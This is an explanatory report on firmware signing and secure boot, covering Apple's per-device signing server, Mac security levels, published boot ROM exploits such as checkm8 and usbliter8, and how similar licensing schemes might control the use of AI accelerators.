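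Apple temporarily banned internet addresses that sent too many signing requests. If a chipmaker did the same, it could block an ordinary update, because 10,000 accelerators in one data center may share a single address. It would have to limit requests by customer or by device instead.

Protecting the signing key is harder than handling the traffic. The key has to be available at all hours, and each backup site needs its own means of signing. Someone who stole the key could approve any version of any firmware for every chip that trusts it, and changing the list of permitted versions would not stop them.

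A chipmaker can limit the damage by tying each signing key to one chip type, as Apple mostly does. It can also keep the key in a hardware module that makes signatures without releasing the key. The module should check the list of permitted versions itself. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the server in front of it can make the module sign anything without stealing the key.

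## Exceptions for older systems, owner-approved software and research devices

Some people have good reasons to run software that a server approving only current versions would reject. A music studio may depend on a program that fails on the latest macOS, a kernel developer has to start a kernel that Apple has never seen, and Apple's own engineers have to install unreleased builds. Apple lets Mac owners lower the requirement themselves, but on the iPhone it grants exceptions only to people and devices it has chosen.

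### The three security levels on a Mac

These levels apply to Macs with Apple silicon, the processors that Apple designs. Such a Mac starts in four stages: the boot ROM, a first loader, iBoot and the kernel. The security level determines which signatures the first loader and iBoot accept.

| Level | Versions the Mac accepts | Signature required | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Security (the default) | Those that Apple is signing at the time of installation | Apple's personalized signature | Old versions are unavailable |
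| Reduced Security | Any macOS version with Apple's global signature | Apple's global signature, which works on any Mac at this level | Versions with known flaws, and outside code in the kernel |
| Permissive Security | The same versions, and kernels that the owner approves | Apple's global signature for iBoot, and the Mac's own signature for the owner's kernel | A kernel that is much easier to take over |

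At Full Security, a Mac requests a device-specific signature from the same Apple server that an iPhone uses. If Apple has stopped issuing these signatures for version 4 of macOS, the owner can still install it by choosing Reduced Security, which accepts the global signature that comes with that version.

Reduced Security also allows kernel extensions, which are third-party software that runs with all the kernel's privileges. A flaw in one can expose the whole system. Apple advises organizations to choose this level only if they depend on old extensions that have no modern replacement. The Eclectic Light Company's *Mastering Secure Boot on Apple silicon* (2024), a guide from an independent Mac website, likewise recommends Full Security unless there is a good reason to choose a lower setting.

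Under Permissive Security, the Mac still checks signatures at every stage, but the owner can run a kernel that Apple hasn't signed. *Introduction to Apple Silicon*, from the Asahi Linux project, which brings Linux to these Macs, identifies the kernel as the first point at which code without Apple's signature can run. Apple still has to sign the loaders and the firmware of the auxiliary processors. A chipmaker could similarly let customers choose their operating system while it controls the firmware underneath.

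Apple limits the damage from owner-approved software in two ways. Each installed system has its own security level, so one Mac can hold macOS at Full Security alongside a Linux system. And when the Mac loads a kernel approved by its owner, some decryption keys become unavailable, which is meant to prevent that kernel from accessing the trusted system's data.

The lower levels also reduce the owner's dependence on Apple's server. According to Asahi Linux, neither level needs a connection to Apple at installation, and an owner can install Linux on a new Mac without ever putting it on a network. If so, Apple's statement that updates always require a connection is too broad for these Macs. But a full restore over a cable still needs Apple's server, even if the owner uses only Linux.

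### How the Mac records the owner's approval

The Mac stores the owner's choice for each installed system in a separate file called a LocalPolicy. The file has the same Image4 format as Apple's tickets, but the Mac's own Secure Enclave signs it.

The Secure Enclave generates the signing key, called the Owner Identity Key, at the factory or during the most recent full erase over a cable, and keeps the private half. The Mac then sends the public half to an Apple server for certification. The first loader trusts the authority behind that certificate, so it trusts policies signed with the key.

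Someone also has to count as the owner. The first person to create an account on a new Mac becomes its machine owner, and can later approve others. Suppose this person wants to start a kernel of their own:

1. The owner shuts the Mac down, then holds the power button until it starts recoveryOS, a small system for repairs and security settings. Malware cannot press the button.
2. The owner enters a password. A program in the Secure Enclave checks the password and how the Mac was started, and refuses the change if either is wrong.
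3. The owner selects Permissive Security with a command-line tool. This sets two fields in the policy. One, smb0, tells the first loader to accept a global signature on iBoot. The other, smb1, tells iBoot to accept a kernel signed by this Mac's Secure Enclave.
4. The owner registers the kernel with another command. The Secure Enclave signs it, and a hash that identifies it goes into the policy.
5. After each change, the Secure Enclave signs the policy with the Owner Identity Key and attaches Apple's certificate.
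6. At the next start, the first loader verifies the policy and then iBoot. iBoot starts the kernel only if it matches the hash in the policy.

The owner has to repeat the procedure to replace the kernel. Asahi Linux avoids this by registering a small loader called m1n1, which then starts Linux. Users can update Linux without returning to recoveryOS, but the chain of verified stages ends at m1n1. According to Asahi Linux's *Apple Silicon Platform Security*, nothing yet guarantees the integrity of the Linux kernel after that.

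Reduced Security relaxes protections less than Permissive Security does, and the owner can select it from a menu in recoveryOS. Apple left Permissive Security out of that menu, so nobody can turn it on with a few careless clicks.

The policy also contains a hash of the manifest of the macOS version it covers, which makes Reduced Security safer than it would be with the global signature alone. Even if an attacker has a validly signed old version, the Mac won't start it until the Secure Enclave has signed a policy that contains the hash of that version's manifest. The signing key is normally locked with a user's password. Apple still warns that Reduced Security does not itself protect against rollback.

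recoveryOS would be an obvious target, since this is where owners lower the level. Apple therefore requires it to start under Full Security rules, whatever the owner has chosen for macOS. Since macOS 12.0.1, each installation has also had its own recoveryOS, which can lower the security of that installation and no other. A flaw in an old system on the same Mac therefore doesn't give an attacker a way to weaken the new one.

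### Why an old policy cannot come back

An owner might use Permissive Security and then return to Full Security. The old policy file still has a valid signature and the right ECID, so an attacker who copied it could try to put it back.

The Secure Enclave prevents this with a nonce, which it keeps in a separate storage chip. Each policy contains the nonce's SHA-384 hash. At startup, the first loader accepts the policy only if this hash matches the hash of the nonce in the chip. Whenever the owner changes any policy, the Secure Enclave replaces the nonce, puts the new hash in every policy on the Mac and signs them again. The copied file still contains the old hash, so the loader rejects it.

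To make the old policy work, the attacker would have to put N back into the storage chip. Apple says that the main processor never receives the raw value, so taking over macOS is not enough, whereas taking over the kernel was enough on jailbroken iPhones. Apple has also moved the settings for System Integrity Protection, which protects macOS from changes by software running on it, out of NVRAM and into the LocalPolicy.

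Two nonces are valid only during a software update, when the Mac keeps the old one alongside the new one so that it can fall back to the previous system if the update fails. A chipmaker that wants reversible updates would need a similar overlap, and should end it as soon as the new firmware has started successfully.

### How others can share or suspend the owner's authority

A company that owns Macs can enroll them in a device management service, which administers them remotely. Two further fields in the policy, smb3 and smb4, make the Secure Enclave accept that service's authentication in place of a local user's. A buyer of many accelerators would probably want the same arrangement, because holding down a button on each of 10,000 machines is impractical. But remote authentication also removes the proof that a person was physically present, so an attacker who takes over the management service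 gains whatever authority the service holds.

Apple can also suspend the owner's authority. If the owner has reported a Mac as lost, Apple's server will not issue the certificates that a newly erased Mac needs to create a policy. If the Mac still has its system, the Find My service can remove the policy nonces from the storage chip. The installed systems then no longer start, but recoveryOS still works and lets the owner reactivate them with an iCloud password.

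This withdraws permission to start software that is already installed, which closing a signing window does not do. It works only if the command reaches the machine, so a thief can block it by keeping the Mac offline, and the owner of an AI chip could do the same.

### The internal service for test builds

According to The iPhone Wiki's *Tatsu Signing Server*, Apple's engineers use a second service called SpiderCab to sign firmware that the public server refuses, including test builds, debugging builds and old versions that it no longer approves. SpiderCab is reportedly reachable only from inside Apple's private network.

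This claim comes from community documentation, and Apple's security guide does not describe such a service. The claim is plausible, since Apple could hardly develop iOS without some way to approve unreleased builds. It also fits amarioguy's finding that only Apple's staff can obtain a manifest that lets a phone mix components from different releases.

The security risk depends on whether ordinary iPhones accept SpiderCab's approvals, which is not publicly known. If they do, one dishonest employee could reopen a closed signing window for a chosen phone, and nobody outside Apple would notice, because the public server's responses would stay the same. If the service signs only for development phones, a leaked approval is useless to a thief or a jailbreaker.

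A chipmaker can give its development chips a different root key, so that chips sold to customers reject anything the internal service signs. Engineers investigating a fault on a customer's chip would then have to request an exception for that one device. The service should record each exception in a log that the people requesting exceptions cannot alter.

### Research iPhones

Outside researchers had long depended on jailbreaks to examine iOS. Apple now lends some of them the Security Research Device, an iPhone they can examine without a jailbreak. Its chip has different fuses, which are tiny links that the manufacturer sets permanently. Researchers can run any program on the device with the privileges of Apple's own software, start a custom kernel, and replace the firmware of two components that guard the phone's memory and decide which code may run.

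For research phones, Apple's server checks whether the phone is on an approved list, rather than checking the software as it does for ordinary phones. The phone sends only its identifier and the hashes of the software, so Apple signs for code it has never seen. This protects the researcher's privacy but prevents Apple from evaluating the code it approves.

The safety of everyone else's phone therefore depends on confining that software to research devices. Apple enforces this on the phone itself as well as through the server's list. The research version of iBoot checks the fuses and halts on a normal phone, and a normal phone doesn't provide the nonce that a research approval requires. If an employee added a customer's phone to the list by mistake, these protections would still stop research software from running on it.

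A research phone is also dangerous to anyone who mistakes it for a normal one, because whoever prepared it can read everything on it. Apple therefore had the phone engraved as confidential property, put a label on its lock screen, and made it start only while charging.

Apple owns the phones and lends them for renewable 12-month terms. Applicants need a record of finding security flaws and must not have worked for Apple in the past year. Recipients must keep the phone on their premises and promptly report any vulnerability they find with it. Apple set October 30, 2026, as the deadline for the year's applications.

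When it invited applications for 2024, Apple credited the program's participants with finding 130 serious vulnerabilities since 2019. It said it had paid rewards for more than 100 reports, with a median of nearly $18,000. Apple's own figures don't show how many of these flaws the same people would have found on ordinary phones. Apple also chooses the participants and requires them to report flaws to it first, so the program is a poor substitute for independent scrutiny of Apple.

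A research accelerator would be harder to confine than a research phone. A phone that starts only on a charger is impractical to carry around, but an accelerator is always plugged in, and one that accepts any firmware can train models as well as other accelerators can. A chipmaker would have to limit the number of research units or reduce their computing power.

### Who holds the authority

The iPhone has no equivalent of the Mac's lower security levels. Apple confirms that iOS does not support global signatures, and the owner cannot turn off the check on the system volume. The owner can, however, remove Background Security Improvements, the small fixes that Apple has been able to send between full updates since iOS 26.1. Removing them returns the phone to the version it had before the fixes, including its flaws, but never to an older version of iOS.

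Yet both devices use the same signing server, ticket format and kind of identifier. But a Mac's loaders also accept a policy that the Mac itself signs on the owner's instructions. Who may give an approval depends on whose keys the boot code trusts and who can change its rules, not on whether signing is per-device. On Intel Macs with the T2 security chip, Apple also built in a Microsoft certificate so that owners could turn on secure startup for Windows, but it left out the separate Microsoft certificate that Linux distributions commonly rely on.

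For an AI chip, owner approval like the Mac's would defeat the purpose if the owner is the adversary. Choosing who should hold that power instead is as much a political decision as a technical one.

A Mac's owner can approve other systems, but only within limits that Apple sets, because Apple certifies the owner's key and Apple's tools have to recognize the approved system. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (June 2026) described a problem caused by a change to those tools. The Asahi installer makes Linux look like a small macOS installation, which had worked from macOS 12 to macOS 26. After people installed the test version of macOS 27, Linux disappeared from the startup menu because the new menu showed only volumes with a certain flag. Earlier versions had ignored this flag, and the Asahi installer had never set it. The data was intact, and Linux still started from the menu of a second installation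 running macOS 26.

AppleInsider's *macos 27 has broken the boot drive selector for some* treated the change as an apparent bug. Asahi Linux, which does not expect Apple to obstruct other systems deliberately, added the flag to its installer and offered existing users a repair option. Until they ran the repair, owners who had only macOS 27's menu could not select a system already approved on their Mac.

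## What remains when the boot ROM is broken

Apple's server can refuse to approve a version, but code on the phone has to enforce the refusal, starting with the boot ROM. Someone who takes control of the boot ROM can skip the ticket check, start a loader that Apple never signed, and have that loader skip every later check. Apple still has its signing key and its server still follows the list of permitted versions, but the phone no longer depends on either.

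Hackers and security researchers published three major flaws of this kind, in 2010, 2019 and 2026. Together, they affect every iPhone Apple introduced from the 3GS in June 2009, its first with personalized signatures, to the second iPhone SE in April 2020.

### Three flaws that Apple could not repair

George Hotz found the first of these boot ROM flaws, limera1n, in 2010. *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), by the security company Trail of Bits, lists the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 as affected, and the fourth-generation iPod touch had the same flaw. Saurik wrote that Apple could not fix it and that jailbreakers could use it to bypass or alter every later stage of startup. This flaw let owners of those devices avoid the nonce comparison.

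In September 2019, axi0mX published the second, checkm8. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists the A5 to A11 processors as vulnerable, which covers phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. An attacker needs the phone in hand, connected to a computer and in DFU mode, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2019-8900*, an entry in a public catalog of flaws. Restarting the phone undoes the attacker's changes. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-8900* (2025) shows that Apple issued this entry more than five years after the flaw became public.

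The third, usbliter8, appeared on June 18, 2026. Paradigm Shift, the security firm that found it, demonstrated it on the A12 and A13 processors and on two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5, in *Introducing usbliter8* (2026). TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) notes that the iPhone 11, which has an A13, could still run Apple's latest system at the time. The flaw also affects other products, including the HomePod mini speaker and the Studio Display monitor, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*.

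| | limera1n | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2010 | 2019 | 2026 |
| iPhones affected | 3GS and 4 | 4S to X | XS and XR to 11, and the second SE |
| Needs the device in hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives an ordinary restart | No | No | No |
| Needed for a downgrade that starts without a computer | Saved approvals | Saved approvals and, from the A7 on, compatible Secure Enclave firmware that Apple still signs | Probably the same as for checkm8 |

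Reports disagree on whether usbliter8 survives a restart. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) says that code installed by the exploit survives. But according to VPNCentral's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain*, the researchers describe the exploit as tethered in their release, which means it has to run again over a cable each time the phone starts. The researchers' description is more reliable, and the code they install may survive only some kinds of reset.

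No flaw of this kind in the A14 or a later processor appears to have become public by the end of 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists. usbliter8 was published seven years and nine months after the A12 went on sale, and checkm8 almost eight years after the first A5 phone. Someone may also know of a flaw for years without publishing it.

### Why owners still needed saved approvals

Most owners who downgrade a phone want it to start without a computer afterward. When no computer runs the exploit, the boot ROM makes its usual checks, so the old system in the phone's storage must have genuine Apple signatures for that phone's ECID.

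Saurik described limera1n as a way to install any version for which the owner had saved the authorization. An iPhone 4 owner who had not saved it before Apple stopped signing that version could still load the version, but needed the exploit at every start. *Futurerestore Guide* describes a similar compromise on 32-bit devices. Owners can install an old version with an invalid ticket, or with one made for another device, but must then start the phone from a computer each time.

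The iPhone 3GS was probably an exception. It had another boot ROM flaw, alloc8, which lets someone with physical access install arbitrary firmware, according to *CVE-2019-9536* (2019), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. If that firmware then starts by itself, the owner needs no saved approval.

When checkm8 appeared, axi0mX expected that it might eventually allow downgrades without Apple's involvement, Digital Trends reported. This was only partly true. More than three years later, markuta (2023), in *How to downgrade checkm8 devices from iOS 15/16*, still told owners that they needed a saved approval for the version they wanted. By closing a signing window, Apple could therefore still restrict owners who had not saved an approval in time, even on phones whose boot ROM they could control.

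### The Secure Enclave as a second check

From the iPhone 5s on, the Secure Enclave was a further obstacle for owners. Its firmware is checked by a separate processor, so taking control of the main processor's boot ROM does not disable that check.

The Enclave has its own nonce, so owners still had to pair an old version of iOS with compatible Enclave firmware that Apple was signing. *Futurerestore Guide* reports that on devices with A7 and A8 processors, the Enclave firmware from iOS 12.4.4 worked with versions back to 11.3. While Apple was signing that firmware, owners with saved tickets could return to 11.3 but no further.

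Compatibility can also be partial. With the Enclave and modem firmware from iOS 15.4.1, an iPhone 8 worked fully with versions back to iOS 14.3, but an iPhone X lost Face ID on anything older than 15.4. According to markuta, the Enclave firmware in iOS 16.0 was incompatible with every earlier version. An owner whose phone had to use that firmware could not get iOS 15 working properly, even with a saved iOS 15 ticket and control of the boot ROM. Apple could therefore limit which old versions were usable years after losing control of the main boot ROM.

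The Enclave also protected the user's encrypted data. An attacker could use checkm8 to run any software on the main processor but, according to CERT.hr's entry, still could not read what the Enclave protects without the phone's PIN or the user's fingerprint.

### The T2 chip in Intel Macs

Apple built the T2 security chip into many of the last Intel Macs. The T2 encrypts the Mac's storage, and Apple says that trust in the macOS startup process begins with it. The chip is based on the A10, so it has the same flaw as the iPhone 7. In September 2020, the developers of checkra1n, a jailbreaking program based on checkm8, added support for the T2.

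The security researcher Niels Hofmans drew wider attention to the problem the following month. MacRumors' *Apple's T2 Chip Has Unpatchable Security Flaw, Claims Researcher [Updated]* (2020) reported claims that an attacker could get around disk encryption, firmware passwords and all of the T2's security checks. The claims did not describe actual attacks.

The T2 has its own Secure Enclave, which should have limited the damage. Hofmans, quoted in *checkra1n T2 Exploit* (2020), wrote that the chip normally stops with a fatal error if it detects an attempt to decrypt data in DFU mode. But the Chinese jailbreaking team Pangu had found a second flaw, called blackbird, which attackers could combine with the boot ROM flaw, according to ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability*. The hacker Siguza, in a post quoted by iMore's *Apple's T2 chip has unpatchable security flaw,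 says researcher*, wrote that the two flaws together give an attacker full control of the Secure Enclave's processor.

Moving the security checks to a separate chip therefore did not protect these Macs from a mistake in that chip. Apple based the T2 on a phone processor, which also exposed its computers to flaws people had found while trying to jailbreak phones. A chipmaker that uses one security processor in several products takes the same risk.

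### Flaws in the Secure Enclave's own startup

Apple has very little control left over old versions on devices with A9 and A10 processors. A later program called turdus merula made Enclave compatibility mostly irrelevant for these devices, which suggests that it gets past the Enclave's check, the second check that the T2 also lost. It also lets owners without saved approvals install old versions if they accept a tethered start.

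Researchers have not shown that usbliter8 breaks the Enclave on the A12 or A13, but Paradigm Shift warns that control of the main boot ROM opens more ways to attack the Enclave. The main processor sets aside memory for the Enclave at startup and sends it the firmware to check, so someone who controls the main processor can send it anything.

Apple has prepared for a flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM on the A13 and later processors. On these chips, a separate circuit called the Boot Monitor controls which code the Enclave's processor may run:

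1. The Enclave's boot ROM loads the firmware and tells the Boot Monitor where it is.
2. The Boot Monitor resets the Enclave's processor and computes a hash of the loaded firmware.
3. It allows that firmware to run, and repeats the procedure whenever the Enclave needs to run new code.
4. At the end of startup, it sends the combined hash to the hardware that produces some of the Enclave's encryption keys.

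Because the keys depend on the firmware's hash, altered firmware gets different keys and cannot decrypt data that the genuine firmware encrypted with its own keys. On the A10 to A12, the Enclave's boot ROM records the hash, so someone who took control of that ROM might be able to record a false one.

The Boot Monitor is meant to withhold the keys that unapproved firmware would need to be useful, though it would not necessarily stop that firmware from running in the Enclave. A designer can apply the same principle to other hardware by having a separate circuit measure the running software and making something valuable depend on the result.

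### What a manufacturer can do after such a flaw appears

A manufacturer can fix the boot ROM in its next chip, but not in the chips it has already sold. Paradigm Shift advises owners of affected devices that newer hardware remains the most effective protection. That may be reasonable for someone with an eight-year-old phone, but replacing 10,000 accelerators would be very expensive for a company, and an owner who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to replace them.

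The signing server is of little help. If the manufacturer refuses all further approvals for the affected model, owners who use the exploit can still start unapproved software, but honest owners can no longer restore a damaged device. Nor can the manufacturer practically refuse only the exploited devices, because Apple's signing request contains no proof of the phone's state.

The manufacturer can still limit the damage by updating other parts of the device. It can fix flaws in the Enclave's firmware, though not in its boot ROM, and that firmware can withhold keys if it detects an abnormal start. Such updates work best for owners who want protection from thieves, since an owner who wants to use the flaw can choose not to install them.

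People continue to improve the exploit. Paradigm Shift's first version could start unsigned software but did not work with Apple's ordinary restore program. Within a month, Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, had made it work with that program on the A12, as reported in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026). A modified A12 accepts an unsigned system in the usual format, much as devices with the two older flaws do. In July, the A13 still could not do this. Apple had added a protection to the A13 that makes it harder to redirect a running program, which delayed the attackers, but Paradigm Shift got past it with a much longer procedure.

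These flaws are far easier to prevent than to deal with afterward. Both checkm8 and usbliter8 work through DFU mode, which lets a phone with damaged storage receive new software over a cable. A chip without this mode would give attackers less code to exploit, but damaged storage could make it permanently useless. Designers can instead keep the mode and contain mistakes in its code. Paradigm Shift thinks the bug behind usbliter8 is in the hardware that handles the USB connection. The A14 and later chips are apparently safe because their boot ROM correctly restricts which memory that hardware can write to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

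### How many checks have to fail

A designer can judge how well a design would survive a flaw by counting the independent checks that must fail before unapproved firmware runs. Two checks are independent only if an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the other. The 17 signatures on an iPhone 3GS count as one check, because control of the boot ROM was enough to bypass them all. Cryptex1 adds no independent check, because it runs on the main processor and has no boot ROM of its own.

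| Aim | iPhone 4 (2010) | iPhone with an A14 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Run unapproved code on the main processor | 1: the main boot ROM | 1: the main boot ROM |
| Use an unapproved system that doesn't work with approved Enclave firmware | 1: the phone has no Enclave | 2: the main and Enclave boot ROMs |
| Also use keys tied to the genuine Enclave firmware | Does not apply | 3: both boot ROMs and the Boot Monitor |

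The first row has not changed since 2010. Apple has made a compromised phone much less useful to an attacker, but one exploitable flaw in the boot ROM is still enough to run unapproved code on the phone's main processor.

The higher numbers also depend on the checks failing independently. Suppose each boot ROM has a 1 in 5 chance of a serious flaw during the chip's life. If the flaws are unrelated, both boot ROMs fail on 1 chip design in 25. If a flaw in the main boot ROM raises the chance of one in the Enclave's to 1 in 2, because the same engineers wrote both or because one attack helps with the other, both fail on 1 design in 10. Using separate teams and code, and keeping the connection between the two processors as narrow as possible, would make the second check more useful.

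A phone needs a working Secure Enclave for access to stored data and for Face ID, so without one it is not much use as a phone. Its main processor can still compute, though, and computation is all that the owner of an AI chip needs. A second security processor on an accelerator would therefore count as another check only if the chip could not do useful work without that processor's participation.

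## Applying the scheme to AI accelerators

Nvidia's AI chips already reject unsigned firmware and some old versions, and they can prove to an outsider which firmware they are running. But Nvidia's security documents don't describe a service like Apple's that approves each installation on each chip, and owners don't need continuing permission to use their chips. Two published designs would require that permission. Both would prevent approvals from being copied or reused in much the same way as Apple's ticket does, but they would approve a chip's computing instead of its firmware installations.

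### What Nvidia's chips check today

Nvidia has strengthened its firmware protection over several generations of GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips it sells as accelerators. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces the effort back to the V100, which authenticated its startup firmware. The T4 added encryption to make it harder for attackers to search the firmware for flaws. The Ampere generation added a separate controller that checks whether Nvidia has revoked the firmware. Nvidia also mentions countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to make it skip or miscalculate a step.

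The H100 belongs to the next generation, Hopper. In the product brief for one version of the card, Nvidia (2024) describes a controller that authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start from it. The controller also provides rollback protection and can revoke keys. Nvidia does not explain how the rollback protection works. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) reasons that it needs secure memory to store the oldest firmware version the chip accepts, which would make it a version ratchet.

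Customers can run into this limit. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use its security features on Hopper server boards that Nvidia does not support going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. It does not specify whether the hardware refuses the old version or Nvidia just won't help with it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used Nvidia's drivers, patents and forum posts to reconstruct how an H100 starts:

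1. A security processor inside the GPU starts from its own boot ROM, which checks that processor's firmware. On boards with the separate controller, the controller checks it too.
2. The driver, the program through which the host computer controls the GPU, tells the security processor where to find the next piece of firmware.
3. The security processor checks Nvidia's signature on that piece and starts it.
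4. That piece loads and checks the firmware that manages the rest of the GPU.

The driver's message in step 2 contains a hash, a public key and a signature, all taken from the firmware file, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The listed contents include no chip identifier and no nonce. The signature is therefore probably the same for every chip of that model, like Apple's global signature. (The security processor presumably also checks that the public key is Nvidia's, since otherwise anyone could sign firmware with a key of their own.)

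An iPhone keeps its firmware in storage, but the driver loads much of an Nvidia GPU's firmware each time the GPU starts. If Nvidia added a chip identifier and a nonce to what it signs, it could approve that firmware at every start. But an owner could avoid further approvals by never restarting the GPU.

The H100 can also produce an attestation report, a signed statement of its firmware and configuration. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. At startup, the chip combines a secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. Software acting for a customer checks the chip's certificates and queries an Nvidia server to see whether any have been revoked. It then gets the expected firmware hashes from another Nvidia server and compares them with those in the report.

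Nvidia built its GPU firmware check for confidential computing, which lets customers run work on a cloud company's machines without the company's staff being able to read it. If the GPU's report shows the wrong firmware, the customer can keep their data off that machine. But a company that runs its own work on its own GPUs can leave confidential computing off, and then its GPUs don't need to pass the check.

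Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, works in much the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that GPUs of both generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the attestation check succeeds. Nvidia therefore already has a way to withhold something from a chip's user until a check succeeds, though here it withholds only the protection of confidential mode.

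| | iPhone | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature | For one chip and one installation | Probably the same for every chip of the model |
| Protection against old versions | Apple closes the signing window | A version ratchet and revocation |
| Identity of the chip | The ECID, which is not secret | A secret key burned into the chip |
| When an online check happens | At every installation | When a customer wants to use confidential computing |
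| Result of a failed check | The installation stops | The customer learns that the GPU is not in the expected state |

There is no public sign that Nvidia requires a server to approve each chip before firmware can be installed or started. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne discuss firmware that needs periodic authorization as something that could be created for existing accelerators, which suggests they knew of none that already had it. This is only weak evidence that accelerators from other makers lack such firmware.

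### A license that the firmware checks

Petrie's 2024 design is a simple version of offline licensing, an earlier proposal under which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date license from a regulator. He wanted a version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips they had already sold.

His license is a small signed file that contains the chip's device ID, a license number and the number of clock cycles it permits. A processor's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, so counting cycles gives a rough measure of how long the chip has been in use. In Petrie's example, one license permits 10¹⁵ cycles. After the usual signature checks at startup, the chip does the following:

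1. It looks in its memory for an unused license. The device ID must match the chip's, the license number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable, and the regulator's signature must be valid.
2. If it finds no such license, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the license number as used and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
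4. It subtracts cycles from the meter as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Like the ECID in Apple's ticket, the device ID prevents an owner from using one approval on thousands of chips. The license number serves the same purpose as the nonce. Apple's server can't issue a ticket until the phone generates a nonce, but the regulator in Petrie's scheme can issue licenses 101 to 110, for example, in advance, because the chip only needs to store the highest number it has used.

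The chip needs no connection when it starts a new license, but its owner can stockpile licenses and keep using the chip after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving an attestation report showing that the chip has used its old ones. Without such a report, the regulator can still limit the stockpile by counting the licenses it has issued for each chip.

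The record of used licenses must also be in memory that the owner cannot revert. Petrie recommends storing it as for a version ratchet, in fuses that the chip can set but never reset. An H100 may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. For chips without suitable memory, he describes a fallback in which the chip generates a request containing random data at startup, and the regulator signs and returns it. This is essentially Apple's nonce, and again the owner must not be able to make the chip repeat an old one.

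Petrie does not mention Apple in this paper or in his later one on security blocks, so these parallels are inferences from how the designs work. He instead cites Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent. He thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build than that restriction, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of work. He estimates that a first working version would take about three months and a more robust one six.

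Licensing works only if the owner cannot replace the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key and is protected by the chipmaker's signature. An owner who could install modified firmware, or a version from before licensing, could use the chip without a license. Petrie therefore calls for raising the ratchet as soon as a chip has the new firmware, and for an attestation report to prove it.

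### Security blocks throughout the chip

One program that enforces the license gives an attacker one place to attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each new chip instead. Each of these security blocks controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data to one side or the other, and works through the following steps:

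1. The block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a 128-bit nonce from a circuit with unpredictable timing. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to whoever grants the authorization.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into its wiring. If the license matches the current nonce, the block increases its allowance.
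5. It subtracts one for every operation. At zero, it stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Because the chip cannot do useful work without the blocks, an owner can't simply ignore them.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each one would need about 40,000 transistors, nearly all for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

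Like a phone that checks its nonce properly, each block accepts only a license made for its current request. Petrie calculates the chance that a new nonce matches one that the authorizer has already licensed. He assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² past licenses

Petrie gives the product as 36 × 10¹², about ten times too high. Dividing the correct figure by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives a chance of about 1 in 10²⁶, instead of his 1 in 10²⁵. Both chances are negligible, but as Apple's repeated nonces showed, such figures are meaningless if the circuit produces predictable numbers. He suggests combining several random sources, and giving some blocks a counter in permanent memory instead.

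A license in the main design covers only the nonce, while Apple's ticket also includes a chip identifier. The nonce alone prevents copying, since no other block is likely to generate the same one. But the authorizer can't determine from it which chip made the request. A company with 1,000 registered chips could submit nonces from 200 smuggled ones and leave 200 registered chips idle to keep the total at 1,000. To prevent this, each chip would have to prove its identity with every request, using a secret key such as the one in the H100. Attackers could then try to extract that key, a risk Petrie's main design avoids.

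The authorizer also has to limit how many licenses it grants. Each valid license adds to the allowance, so an owner could build up a large reserve on a running chip by requesting licenses faster than the chip uses them. The owner loses the reserve when the chip loses power. A maximum allowance in each block would prevent a large reserve from building up.

| | Apple's ticket | Petrie's firmware license | Petrie's security blocks |
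|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Installing one version | A number of clock cycles | A number of operations |
| Which chip can use it | The one with that ECID | The one with that device ID | The one whose block generated the nonce |
| What prevents reuse | A nonce | A license number that must keep rising | A nonce for each block |
| What checks it | The boot ROM and later loaders | The firmware | Thousands of separate circuits |
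| Can the owner save it for later? | No, if the nonce works | Yes | Only as allowance on a running chip |
| Does it specify the firmware? | Yes, by hash | No | No |
| What happens at the end | It has no end | The chip stops | Each block stops its part of the chip |

### Approving installation or approving operation

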